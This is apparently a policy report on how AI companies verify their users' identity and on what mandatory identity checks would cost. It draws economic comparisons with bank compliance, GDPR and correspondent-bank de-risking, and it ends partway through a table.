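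| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals | Identity, a description of their work and proof of security controls | They use models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak | Security professionals | Identity, professional purpose and, for individuals, a security key | They use standard access |

### Other developers

It is unclear to what extent Google, xAI and the main Chinese developers have adopted similar checks. In April 2025, IT Brew compared OpenAI's check with controls that Microsoft and Google offered their business customers. Those controls let a company decide which of its staff may use a model, but the supplier does not necessarily learn from them who the company is or what it intends to do.

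A chatbot company in China may already know who its domestic users are because of the country's real-name registration, but its identity checks for customers abroad could differ.

### Why the companies check

The companies say they check identity mainly to prevent misuse. OpenAI introduced its organization check to reduce unsafe use of its models, and Anthropic says its checks help prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Identity checks can deter someone who fears the police and make it harder for a banned user to return with a new account. However, a person's identity reveals little about what they plan to do, so the security programs also ask about an applicant's work.

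A second motive may be to protect the models from copying. A rival can send a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, and it may spread the requests over many accounts to avoid notice. 新智元 gives this as one reason for OpenAI's limit on reusing documents, though OpenAI officially cited unsafe use at the time. To detect copying, the company needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person more than it needs that person's name.

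Protecting minors requires only an age. Yoti's selfie check shows that a company can establish one without learning a name or seeing a document.

Country restrictions are harder to enforce this way. OpenAI accepts documents only from places it supports, and it has been tightening its limits on high-risk organizations and jurisdictions, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in. The June version of Anthropic's identity page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for banning someone after a check. But a passport shows a person's nationality, not where they live or who employs them. An engineer in Singapore could pass with a Singaporean passport while working for a company whose parent is in Shenzhen. The November chip rule is meant to find that kind of connection, which a passport and selfie check cannot reveal.

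Another reason for identity checks, according to 新智元, is that AI models increasingly act for their users, such as by booking flights or changing files. If such an action causes harm, someone may need to establish who gave the instruction.

### What Congress and the White House have proposed

Three bills before Congress would regulate the most advanced models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. It does not list user identification among their shared features. One or more of the bills may still require it, but their main purpose is to find out what a model can do before its public release.

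The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish reports on their models' capabilities and risks and to tell the government about serious safety incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). The bill would also make large developers disclose their own beneficial owners. This requirement borrows from the rules for banks but applies to the AI company instead of its customers.

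The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could perhaps approve a model on the condition that only vetted customers get the full version, so the bill could lead to identity checks even if it did not mention them.

According to Roll Call, the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 sets up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Those reviews examine the models rather than identify their users, but the government has also influenced who may use certain models. That same month, it used export controls to make Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations with the government's approval. The government also helps review applicants for Specialized Access, so with both kinds of involvement, the top level of access is less of a private decision than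 the other levels.

Bills to protect children would affect ordinary users more directly. The GUARD Act would make people prove their age before using a chatbot, and a ticked box or typed birth date would not be enough. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* reports that the bill's definition of a chatbot is broad enough to include customer support systems and AI search. A separate bill would require chatbot providers to use age estimation technology, according to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). OpenAI already uses this technology, so the second bill would probably cost it less than it would cost a new company without such a system.

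### Why it matters that the checks are voluntary

The same reasoning applies to a wider identity rule. OpenAI and Anthropic already use outside firms to check documents, run application portals, and have staff who handle appeals. If Congress required roughly what they do now, they would have little to add, while a smaller competitor would have to set up the whole process.

The incumbents' advantage would shrink if the rule required more than they already do. Anthropic has tens of millions of monthly users, most of whom have presumably never shown it a document. If 20 million of them had to, and 1% failed for an innocent reason such as a blurred photograph, Anthropic would have 200,000 people to help. A rule modeled on banking might also make the companies keep records for years and ask business customers about their beneficial owners. Currently, Persona deletes the images from ChatGPT's age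 checks within a week, and Anthropic's list of what an organization should have ready does not include the names of its owners.

Without a mandate, a company that checks its customers' identities risks losing some of them to one that does not, and it can respond by dropping the check. Discord, a messaging service, chose Persona for its age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected. They did not want to give identity documents to a firm with ties to the investor Peter Thiel, whose venture firm backs both Persona and Anthropic. The case is only a partial parallel because users objected to the supplier as well as to handing over documents. OpenAI might also relax its rules, as its support staff told one customer that some advanced models might later become available to all organizations without verification.

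So far, though, the two AI companies have mostly added checks. Anthropic kept Persona despite similar criticism and extended verification to businesses, and OpenAI replaced its limit of one organization per document every 90 days with a stricter one. They may have lost few customers, or they may accept the loss. The present checks give most customers little reason to leave, because an organization that fails OpenAI's check keeps its existing access and most Claude users probably don't need Mythos. A legal duty to identify everyone would test customers' patience much more, and individual companies could no longer drop the checks in response to complaints.

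## Why compliance costs weigh more on small firms

A company that has to identify its customers must write procedures, train staff, take legal advice and set up secure storage before it checks anyone. It then pays something for each check, such as a verification company's fee or an employee's time. If F is the yearly fixed cost of the program, n is the number of customers and v is the cost of each check, then:

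cost per customer = F/n + v

Suppose F is $600,000 and v is $3. A firm with 10 million customers pays $3.06 per customer, including 6 cents of fixed cost, while a firm with 5,000 customers pays $123, including $120 of fixed cost. The disadvantage shrinks quickly with growth, and a firm with 200,000 customers pays $6 per customer. Under this formula, the disadvantage is therefore large mainly for very small firms and for new ones, which have to pay F before they have many customers.

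The burden also depends on how much each customer spends. If the 5,000 customers are businesses that pay $20,000 a year, $123 is 0.6% of revenue. If they are individuals who pay $20 a month, it is about half.

The example uses the same F and v for every firm. In practice, a small firm might manage with a simpler program, which would narrow the gap, but a large firm might also automate its checks and pay less for each one, which would widen it.

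### What banks of different sizes spend

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated what each of 11 banks and credit unions spent in 2018 to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act (*Anti-Money Laundering*, 2020). GAO chose institutions of different types, sizes and locations. It counted labor, software and payments to outside firms, but not fines or indirect costs such as office space.

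Total compliance costs ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. The three smallest institutions spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, roughly three times the share spent by the three largest (about 0.6%).

Size only partly explained the differences in compliance costs. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020), the shares ranged from 0.4% to 2.4%. The largest banks spent 0.5% and 0.7%, so at least one smaller institution seems to have spent a lower share than they did. GAO attributes such differences partly to the banks' procedures and the kinds of customers they serve. Eleven institutions cannot represent thousands, but GAO notes that other studies also found proportionally higher costs at smaller banks when they compared costs with assets.

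These figures cover much more than identity checks. On average, due diligence, which includes identifying customers, made up 29% of the cost. Reports to the authorities made up 28%, general compliance program requirements such as training and independent testing 18%, and software and outside firms 17%. If the 29% average held for the smallest institutions, due diligence would have cost them about 0.6% of operating expenses.

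In GAO's data, F also varies between institutions. One small credit union spent about $2,600 on due diligence in a year when it opened fewer than 200 accounts. That is at least $13 per new account, close to the $15 average across the 11 institutions. Its cost per account was far below the $123 in the example because its program cost far less than $600,000.

The cost of introducing the beneficial ownership rule, which took effect in 2018, scaled in much the same way. A very large bank spent an estimated $3.7 million to assign two senior employees to the project for two years, update its systems and train about 4,000 people. In 2018 it opened over 36,000 accounts for companies and other legal entities, so the cost was about $100 per account. The smallest institution, a credit union, opened one such account and spent less than $100 on the change, so it had no disadvantage per customer.

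Small banks still spent a larger share of their budgets on compliance overall, so their compliance costs were not fully proportional to the size of their business. Even a bank with a few hundred simple accounts needs a compliance officer, training and an independent test of its program.

In *Compliance Costs, Economies of Scale and Compliance Performance* (2018), Dahl, Fuchs, Meyer and Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a similar gap with a different method. They used three annual surveys of community banks, the smaller banks that mostly lend locally. Banks with less than $100 million in assets reported compliance costs of about 10% of noninterest expenses, compared with about 5% for banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. The percentages are much higher than GAO's because the surveys covered banking regulation in general, including consumer protection and lending rules. The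 banks also estimated their own costs, and bankers who resent regulation may have overstated them.

Industry totals are less useful here because they don't show whether small firms pay more than their share. LexisNexis Risk Solutions has put the cost of financial crime compliance in the US at tens of billions of dollars a year, but it extrapolates from a survey instead of examining accounts as GAO did. The company also sells compliance software, so it gains when banks see the problem as large and growing.

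### Did the costs close banks or keep new ones out?

A higher relative cost does not necessarily change who is in the market. A small bank might accept a lower profit, charge slightly more or cut back on customers who are expensive to serve. The banks in GAO's study generally did not try to recover compliance costs directly from customers, but they did limit access to some higher-risk services.

Under this formula, firms can save money by merging. Two firms with 5,000 customers each and an F of $600,000 would save $600,000 a year by combining their programs. The number of American commercial banks has fallen from more than 14,000 in the mid-1980s to about 4,000, but the decline began long before the USA PATRIOT Act made customer identification programs mandatory. States and then Congress removed limits on branching across state lines, which allowed large banks to buy small ones far from home.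 Large banks also gained an advantage from technology and from the failures that followed the savings and loan crisis and the 2008 financial crisis.

New banks are a cleaner test, because a founder can compare the cost of compliance with the expected profit before committing any money. More than 100 banks a year opened in the US before the 2008 crisis, and almost none in the years just after it, when regulation also became stricter. Adams and Gramlich, in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, modeled decisions to open banks between 1976 and 2013. They estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without a change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. Regulation may still have deterred some founders, but customer identification was only a small part of what changed after 2008, and banks had already been identifying customers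 for years.

The banking evidence therefore supports the claim that compliance costs small firms relatively more, but it is much weaker evidence that identity checks in particular caused small banks to disappear.

### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a second test case, from a market closer to AI. It took effect across the European Union in May 2018 and imposed duties on technology companies of every size at once, so researchers could compare the market just before and after.

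Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites, such as advertising and audience measurement companies. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

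Small suppliers did lose business, but this was because websites dropped them, not directly because of F/n. Perhaps websites did so because they could be liable for their suppliers' mistakes and a famous name seemed safer. AI customers could react the same way. Under the chip rule that took effect in November, a manufacturer needs to know who will use its chips, so it may prefer to sell to a large cloud company with an established compliance department rather than to an unfamiliar small one. The small company would lose out even if its own checks were cheap and thorough.

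*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that, after GDPR took effect, about a third of available apps left the market and the entry of new apps fell by half. This is much stronger evidence of deterred entry than the banking studies provide. Many apps earn little or nothing, so even a modest fixed cost can exceed what the developer expects to make. But an identity check at sign-up would usually require fewer changes than GDPR, which governs how a company collects and uses personal data throughout its business. The study also had few unaffected apps for comparison, because apps sell worldwide.

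### What the government expected cloud companies to pay

The only detailed official estimate of compliance costs for computing is in the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which proposes making US cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule, so nobody has been able to compare the estimate with actual costs.

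The department estimated that the rule would affect a core group of about 25 cloud providers. Its upper estimate of 1,837 firms added all 1,812 US companies that the Census Bureau classified as telecommunications resellers, of which 1,791, or 99%, had 500 or fewer employees. The department acknowledged that most of these resellers probably did not resell cloud services, and that it had no data on how many did. The upper estimate is therefore a ceiling, and the rule would probably have burdened far fewer than 1,791 small businesses.

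It then estimated the work in hours. Including benefits and overhead, it priced an operations manager at $118 an hour and a lawyer at $157. The tables in the Federal Register (2024) give the following costs for each firm:

| Task | When | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | Once | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Developing a customer identification program | Once | $9,440 | $9,440 |
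| Checking new customers | Every year | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the program | Every year | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying compliance to the department | Every year | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Educating foreign resellers | Once, if the firm has any | $15,730 | $15,730 |
| Processing reports on resellers and AI training | Every year, if applicable | $4,084 | $11,000 |

The department assumed that each check would take an employee about 20 minutes and cost $39. Its low estimate is based on 100 new accounts a year and its high estimate on 1,000. Updating is expensive in the high estimate because the department assumed three rounds of changes a year, each taking up to two weeks of a manager's time and three days of a lawyer's.

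The estimated yearly cost for the whole industry ranges from $276,633 to $171.7 million, with one-time costs spread over ten years. The high estimate is about 620 times the low one, mostly because it is based on all 1,837 firms setting up a program, compared with only 20 in the low estimate.

Under the formula, a firm with no foreign resellers would pay $17,847 in fixed costs plus $39 per new customer in its first year, using the department's low estimates for everything except the number of checks. That comes to about $217 per customer for a firm with 100 new customers, $57 for one with 1,000, and just over $39 for one with 100,000. The smallest firm's disadvantage is large in relative terms, but its first-year bill is under $22,000, and few firms would close over that amount.

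### What the estimate left out

The department counted only the working hours of managers and lawyers. Its tables omit the cost of hiring a verification company, having software engineers rebuild the sign-up process, and storing passport images securely. The proposal required firms to keep these records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized companies such as web hosts and data centers, objected to these omissions. It reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. That is over 100 times the department's figure of $9,440.

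The gap is so large partly because the two figures cover different tasks. The department's estimate covers two weeks of a manager's time to assess risks and design procedures, while the member company's includes building a working system. Many cloud providers would have to add document checks, possibly with live photographs, to software that wasn't designed for them. Still, the $1 million figure comes from a single unnamed company with an incentive to give a high number, and the coalition did not publish a breakdown.

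The coalition also called the figure of $39 per check far too low. It cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. The same survey describes teams of 500 to 3,000 employees that mostly complete 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, or at most eight per employee. Such reviews must involve complicated corporate clients, so they are a poor guide to the cost of identifying someone who rents a server.

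GAO's figures are a better comparison. The institutions it studied spent between $5 and $44 per new account, so the department's $39 estimate is toward the upper end of that range. The department was more optimistic about time than about money. Bank staff needed about 30 minutes on average to open a personal account and over an hour for a business account. At the department's rate of $118 an hour, an hour-long check would cost three times its estimate. A cloud company with mostly business customers would have reason to worry about this cost, especially because it would have to find and verify those customers' beneficial owners.

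The number of checks could also be much higher than the department assumed, because providers might have to verify Americans too. The coalition added that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover web hosting or even virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's internet traffic. A web host could easily open more than 1,000 accounts a year.

Some omissions, by contrast, raise the department's cost estimate. The proposal let a reseller adopt its cloud supplier's program, and let firms apply for an exemption if they had other strong protections against abuse. The department ignored both options and assumed that every company would develop its own program.

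### What the comments say about small firms

According to the coalition, companies with enough resources would respond to an unclear rule by checking more than the law required, while small ones would operate under constant legal uncertainty. The proposal asked for a "risk-based" program suited to each firm's size and services. That flexibility should help a small firm with simple services, but the firm still has to decide how much checking is enough. Unlike a large company with its own lawyers, it may have to hire one to answer that question, so a flexible rule can raise its fixed costs even while reducing the number of checks it has to make.

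Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the requirements "cost prohibitive, particularly for new market entrants and small businesses". Voci wrote that small providers already struggle to pay for tools that detect fraud and stolen accounts, and that identity checks would be paid for from the same budget. Voci asked the department to drop the requirement or else apply it in tiers based on a firm's size, complexity and risk.

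The Chamber's and the coalition's comments should not count as two independent assessments, because they probably drew on a shared draft or source. Both say that providers would have to "set up entirely new compliance teams to develop, implement, and maintain" the checks, and both continue with nearly the same sentence about banks. The Chamber's members also include global cloud companies, which had their own reasons to oppose the rule. Microsoft, for example, asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

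Some providers might not be able to comply at any price. *Comments on "E.O. 13984/E.O. 14110"* (2024), from the blockchain trade group The Digital Chamber, describes decentralized services, in which many independent operators contribute computing resources to a shared network. These operators are often small and may have no direct relationship with the people who use their machines. The group wanted the department to exclude many such services from the rule.

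The number of small firms a rule affects can depend on how regulators define "small." When regulators proposed customer identification programs for investment advisers in 2024, they used a size standard under which only 389 advisers counted as small. Under the federal Small Business Administration's standard, more than 17,000 would have qualified, according to its Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Submits Comments on SEC and FinCEN Joint Proposed Rule* (2024). An agency that counts so few firms as small has little reason to design a rule around them.

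### How far thresholds help

A common reply to these concerns is that a well-designed threshold would spare small firms. The threshold Egan and Heim suggested would exempt nearly every company that doesn't develop the most capable AI models.

That protects small customers, but not necessarily small providers. A small cloud company with one customer above the threshold would need procedures, records and a way to report to the government, with only that customer to spread the cost over. It could probably afford this, since a training run like GPT-4's would bring in about $28 million, and even a $1 million compliance program would take less than 4% of that. A provider too small to host such a run would have almost nothing to do beyond checking that its customers stayed below the threshold.

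The 2024 proposal had no such threshold for identity checks, and the department rejected an exemption for small providers. It argued that malicious customers could use even a small provider to attack an entire network. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because a hacker would look for a cheap server from a provider that doesn't check identities. But a company can't train a frontier model with a small provider, which doesn't have enough chips. Exempting small firms is therefore much safer under a rule about large training runs than under one about hacking.

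The rule now in force has a threshold of roughly 760 H100s for certain Chinese and other customers. Renting that many chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour costs about $13 million. Even a review at the top of Fenergo's range, $4,500, would be a trivial share of the revenue from such a customer. A small data center is more likely to struggle with the cost of getting legal advice on whether the rule applies and of answering its chip supplier's questions.

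### Buying the checks from another company

Another reply is that a small company can pay a specialist such as Persona or Yoti for each check, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, instead of building its own system. The specialist spreads its fixed costs over many clients, and the small company pays a higher cost per check (v) but a much lower fixed cost (F).

Suppose buying checks from an outside provider reduces the fixed cost F from $600,000 to $60,000 but raises the cost per check v from $3 to $5. The firm with 5,000 customers then pays $17 per customer ($12 in fixed costs plus $5 for the check) instead of $123. The firm with 10 million customers would still use its own system, which costs $3.06 per customer, because buying checks would cost just over $5. The two options cost the same at 270,000 customers, where the $540,000 saving in fixed costs equals the extra $2 per check. In this example,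 outside verification reduces the small firm's cost per customer from about 40 times the large firm's to less than six times.

How much a provider saves by hiring a verification company depends on how much work it still has to do. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition notes that the provider must still choose the company, connect its service to the sign-up process and rebuild that process around it. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would also have had to complete the annual certification, keep the records and decide what to do when a check failed. A verification company can report that a passport looks genuine, but it usually won't take over the provider's legal responsibility.

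Banks have had many years to buy such services. All but one of the institutions in GAO's study paid for specialized software or outside firms, yet the smallest still spent about three times the share of their budgets on compliance that the largest did. The gap might have been wider without that help. Resellers could perhaps save more by adopting their supplier's program, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a "consortium" route to exemption that several providers could take together.

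### Which AI companies would feel it

For companies that train frontier models, the fixed cost of identity checks is minor beside the cost of chips, salaries, data and failed experiments, and the leading models of 2026 cost far more to train than GPT-4 did. The cost of a compliance department will not deter a newcomer that can raise that much money. The cost per check matters more to these companies. If one of them had to check 20 million users at $3 each, it would pay $60 million, and many of those users may be on free plans and pay no subscription. A rival with 1 million users would pay $3.60 per user under the formula, compared with $3.03 for the larger company, a gap too small to decide which of them survives.

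Smaller model developers are more exposed. A startup might train a specialized medical model for $500,000 and sell access to 200 clinics. A compliance program costing $600,000 a year would exceed the cost of training the model and add $3,000 a year to the cost of serving each clinic. The startup would be exempt from a rule limited to the most capable or dangerous models, but a rule for all AI models could put it out of business unless it found a much cheaper way to comply.

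The department found that four large providers dominated cloud computing, a position they reached without any general duty to check identities. An identity rule might help them keep it, but the effect on smaller competitors would vary. Companies that rent out large AI clusters have few customers and earn a great deal from each, so they can afford thorough checks. A company that rents out small servers for $5 a month earns $60 a year from each customer, and a single $39 check would take 65% of that. The large providers also sell cheap servers, but they can recover the cost of a check if the customer grows and buys more services.

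Resellers are less able to absorb costs because they earn only the difference between the wholesale price and what they charge. Adopting the supplier's customer identification program would spare them most of the fixed cost. However, the supplier might then want to know who their customers are, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that this information is commercially valuable. A cloud company that sells directly to the public could use it to approach the reseller's best customers. A reseller might therefore pay for its own program even if the supplier's is cheaper.

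Startups that build products on another company's model currently face very few of these compliance costs. A company that makes software for lawyers, for example, may have to pass OpenAI's organization check, but it does not normally have to identify the lawyers who use its product. A rule could extend that duty to startups, as the 2024 proposal would have done for foreign resellers of cloud services. If 1,000 such startups each needed a program costing $600,000 a year, their fixed costs would total $600 million a year, and many of them would be checking the same people. If the model's developer did the checking instead, the startups would avoid that expense but would have to send their users for checks by a supplier that may also be a competitor.

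## Why large banks cut off whole countries, and whether AI providers would do the same

A large bank can afford to check almost any customer, but it may decide that some bring in too little to justify the checks or the risk of a fine. Dropping such customers as a class is called de-risking. In the best-documented case, large international banks stopped serving banks in smaller and poorer countries, which made it harder for honest companies there to trade abroad.

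### How a payment crosses a border

Suppose a shop in Chicago buys tables from a furniture maker in Sarajevo. Their banks probably have no accounts with each other, so the shop's bank can't pay the Bosnian bank directly. A large international bank can handle the payment if the Bosnian bank has an account with it. The large bank adds the shop's payment to that account, and the Bosnian bank credits the furniture maker. The large bank is called the correspondent, and the Bosnian bank is called the respondent.

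Correspondents also help companies that don't yet trust each other to trade. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the exporter once the exporter shows that it has shipped the goods. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, note that few banks do this work because each relationship has high fixed costs. The five largest US banks hold 92% of the country's trade finance claims, and only ten banks in Italy offer trade finance. If a handful of banks stop serving a country, its companies have few others to turn to.

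The correspondent never meets the furniture maker and relies on the Bosnian bank to know its own customers, although FATF's standards also require the correspondent to identify the parties to a cross-border payment. *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025) describes how every bank in the chain repeats the sanctions and money-laundering checks, which adds cost and delay.

### When a customer is worth keeping

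Let R be the yearly revenue from a customer, C the cost of checking it, p the chance each year that it leads to a penalty, and L the size of that penalty. Then:

expected profit = R − C − p × L

Suppose a respondent bank pays its correspondent $40,000 a year in fees and costs $25,000 a year to check. If the respondent also brings a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $1 billion fine, the expected penalty is $10,000 and the correspondent makes $5,000. If prosecutors become stricter and the chance triples, the expected penalty rises to $30,000 and the correspondent loses $15,000 a year, even though the respondent may be as honest as before.

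The correspondent could raise its fees, but it would have to charge $60,000 to earn the same $5,000, and the respondent might not be able to pay that. It could also check more carefully. But if another $10,000 of checks brought the chance back down to 1 in 100,000, the correspondent would still lose $5,000, so closing the account would be cheaper.

A correspondent can drop a whole country for the same reason. Suppose it spends $30,000 a year keeping up with a country's laws, company registers and politics, and earns $12,000 a year from each of three respondents there, leaving a profit of $6,000. If one respondent leaves, the correspondent runs a loss of $6,000 a year and has reason to drop the other two, however well run they are. It would also have to pay to find out which respondents are safe, and a bank will not spend $10,000 investigating an account that earns $5,000.

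No bank knows p this precisely. Managers who could lose their jobs over a scandal may also give a large fine more weight than it has in the formula, and so close more accounts.

### The BNP Paribas penalty and the retreat that followed

Governments have had laws against financial crime in international payments since the 1970s, but enforced them weakly until after the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2012, HSBC received a $1.9 billion fine for money laundering, then the largest of its kind. In June 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas received an $8.9 billion fine for violating US sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion for litigation. The Justice Department also made clear that it could bring a case in an American court over any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the US financial system.

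BNP Paribas had removed information from more than $190 billion of wire transfers to hide where they were going, according to De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz (2022), in *Global Payment Disruptions and Firm-Level Exports*. A bank that checked its respondent banks in good faith had less to fear, but it could not be sure how much less. De Haas and colleagues report that banks were uncertain how much due diligence was enough and that rules differed between countries. Banks therefore spent more on compliance staff and expected larger fines. Correspondent banking, previously a low-risk business, now looked high-risk, and its margins were still low.

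The most detailed international counts come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a central bank committee. It uses records from SWIFT, the network that carries most payment messages between banks, and counts the foreign banks that receive messages from each country. According to CPMI (2023), the number of active relationships fell in every region between 2011 and 2022:

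| Region | All currencies | US dollar payments |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47.1% | −49.9% |
| Oceania | −37.8% | −55.1% |
| Africa | −34.2% | −40.9% |
| Europe, excluding Eastern Europe | −34.2% | −41.4% |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −45.6% |
| Asia | −29.9% | −39.1% |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% |

The timing partly fits the BNP Paribas explanation. Africa lost 0.5% of its relationships in 2012 and 1.5% in 2013, but more than 5% a year from 2016 to 2018. But the decline began before the fine, and Latin America and the Caribbean lost 4.1% in 2012. In October 2025, Smets was still using counts that ended in 2022, so it is hard to tell whether the worldwide decline has slowed since then.

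A similar percentage loss matters much more in places that have few correspondent banking relationships. Western Europe still had over 22,000 after losing 31.4%, while Micronesia had 23 after losing 43.9%. The Pacific lost 60%, twice the world average, according to the World Bank's *Safeguarding financial lifelines in the Pacific* (2025). Global banks blamed high compliance costs, low profits and the perceived risk of money laundering. Nauru's only lender, Australia's Bendigo Bank, announced plans to leave in 2025, the NZ Herald reported. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the remaining links as "unsustainably low", and the Forum is using $68 million of World Bank financing partly to arrange a backup service.

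### What happened to the exporters

In late 2019, Borchert and colleagues invited 131 respondent banks to take an online survey about the previous ten years. Ninety-one banks in 28 economies completed it, mostly in eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and North Africa. Of these, 37% said the main reason correspondent banking had declined was that it did not bring in enough business to justify the extra due diligence, and 32% said it was that correspondents had left because of stricter enforcement. Only 3% cited lower demand from their own customers. Banks that still had access to these services reported that the cost rose by an average of 35% between 2017 and 2019.

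Borchert and colleagues measured the effect on companies in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They knew when each of 23 local banks had lost correspondents and where its branches were. They counted a company as affected if at least one bank with a branch in its town had lost a correspondent, whether or not the company used that bank. They then paired each affected exporter with an unaffected one in the same country and industry, with similar exports, assets and productivity, and compared how the two groups did afterwards. The matched sample had 23,751 exporters in 706 towns and cities.

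In the year of the loss, affected companies were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than their matches. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Their export revenue was 53.2% lower after two years, counting those that had stopped exporting. Some sold more at home, but not enough to replace the lost exports. Affected companies employed 3.3% fewer people within a year and 11.8% fewer after four.

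The study has since changed. *Broken Relationships*, the journal version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, reaches the same main conclusion in its abstract but adds that some companies closed and that smaller ones suffered most. The abstract matches that of a 2024 version, whose results Borchert and De Haas summarized in an IPP Media column, *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). They count a company as affected only if its own main bank lost a correspondent. An affected company's chance of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 points after four years, when its export revenue was 57% lower.

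The 19.8 points are a safer figure to quote than the 35.2. One would expect a company to suffer more when its own bank loses a correspondent than when some bank in its town does, and in the first year it did. After four years, however, the town-level effect was larger. This may be because the data include a main bank mostly for larger companies, which can cope better, but the 35.2 could also be an overestimate. One of the two statistical methods in the 2023 paper also found small differences between affected and unaffected companies before any correspondent had left, which slightly weakens the comparison. Both methods show that the harm was large and grew for years.

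Borchert and colleagues also compared trade in 17 countries before and after June 2014. One group of these countries had lost an average of 19% of their correspondent banks, and the other 7%. Export growth was 8 percentage points lower in the first group than in the second, and import growth was 24 points lower. In the four-country study, De Haas and colleagues found less damage where the local banks were state-owned, perhaps because those banks were under less pressure to pass on higher costs.

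Companies could not easily switch to an unaffected bank because in many towns several banks had lost correspondents. On average, about 60% of the branches in an affected town belonged to such banks. The survey in *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe* (Borchert, de Haas and colleagues, 2021) found that local banks replaced some lost partners with Russian and Austrian banks, but these were imperfect substitutes. Access to the US financial system was especially hard to replace.

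### Other explanations for the decline

These results measure what happens after a correspondent bank leaves, whatever its reason. The claim that compliance made it leave depends on the survey and the timing, and the survey's respondents may not know why they were dropped.

Correspondent banks gave a more mixed account. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) cites a 2017 survey in which about 40% of banks said they had ended relationships because their business strategy had changed. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of due diligence or for other reasons, and 22% mentioned compliance or reputation. After the financial crisis, many banks were earning less and wanted less risk, so they might have closed some of these accounts even without new fines.

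Falling demand is a weak explanation for the loss of correspondent banking relationships. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) reports that between 2011 and 2022, Fiji lost 66% of its relationships while the number of transactions rose by 43%, and Samoa lost 52% while transactions rose by 39%. Bank mergers don't explain much either, since most of the large ones took place before 2012.

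Risk explains part of the pattern. Rice and von Peter found that countries FATF had repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than otherwise similar countries. More corrupt countries also lost more, and faster-growing ones lost fewer. These findings concern the risk of the country, however, and an honest bank in a corrupt country gains nothing from being honest. Risk also can't explain the whole pattern, because Northern Europe lost 35.8% of its correspondent relationships and West Africa only 22.5%.

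De-risking made payment routes longer and more expensive for most countries, but few lost access completely. In 2018, a bank could reach most other countries directly or through a single intermediary country, and Rice and von Peter found only eight destinations that payments could not reach by any route they could trace.

### How large a penalty an AI provider would face

In the profit test, a company drops a customer when the chance of a penalty exceeds (R − C) / L, the profit from that customer divided by the size of the penalty. For the respondent bank in the example, that threshold is $15,000 divided by $1 billion, or about 1 in 67,000. An AI provider with the same profit from a customer and the same potential fine would have the same threshold.

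An AI provider's fines would probably be smaller relative to its revenue than a bank's. The 2024 proposal for cloud companies relied on the same sanctions law that BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to conspiring to break. That law caps a civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a bank, the transaction is the customer's money, which is far larger than the bank's fee. BNP Paribas paid less than 5% of the sums it had disguised, but probably many times what it had earned from moving them. For a cloud company, the transaction is more naturally the rent the customer pays, so the maximum penalty grows with the company's own revenue.

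The table shows the chance of a penalty at which each customer stops being worth keeping. It assumes that the chat company keeps half of a $20 monthly subscription and pays $3 for the check, and that the data center keeps 20% of the rent on 760 H100 chips at $2 an hour:

| Customer | Yearly profit before any penalty | Penalty | Chance at which the customer is not worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
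| Respondent bank | $15,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 67,000 |
| Chat subscriber | $117 | $250,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
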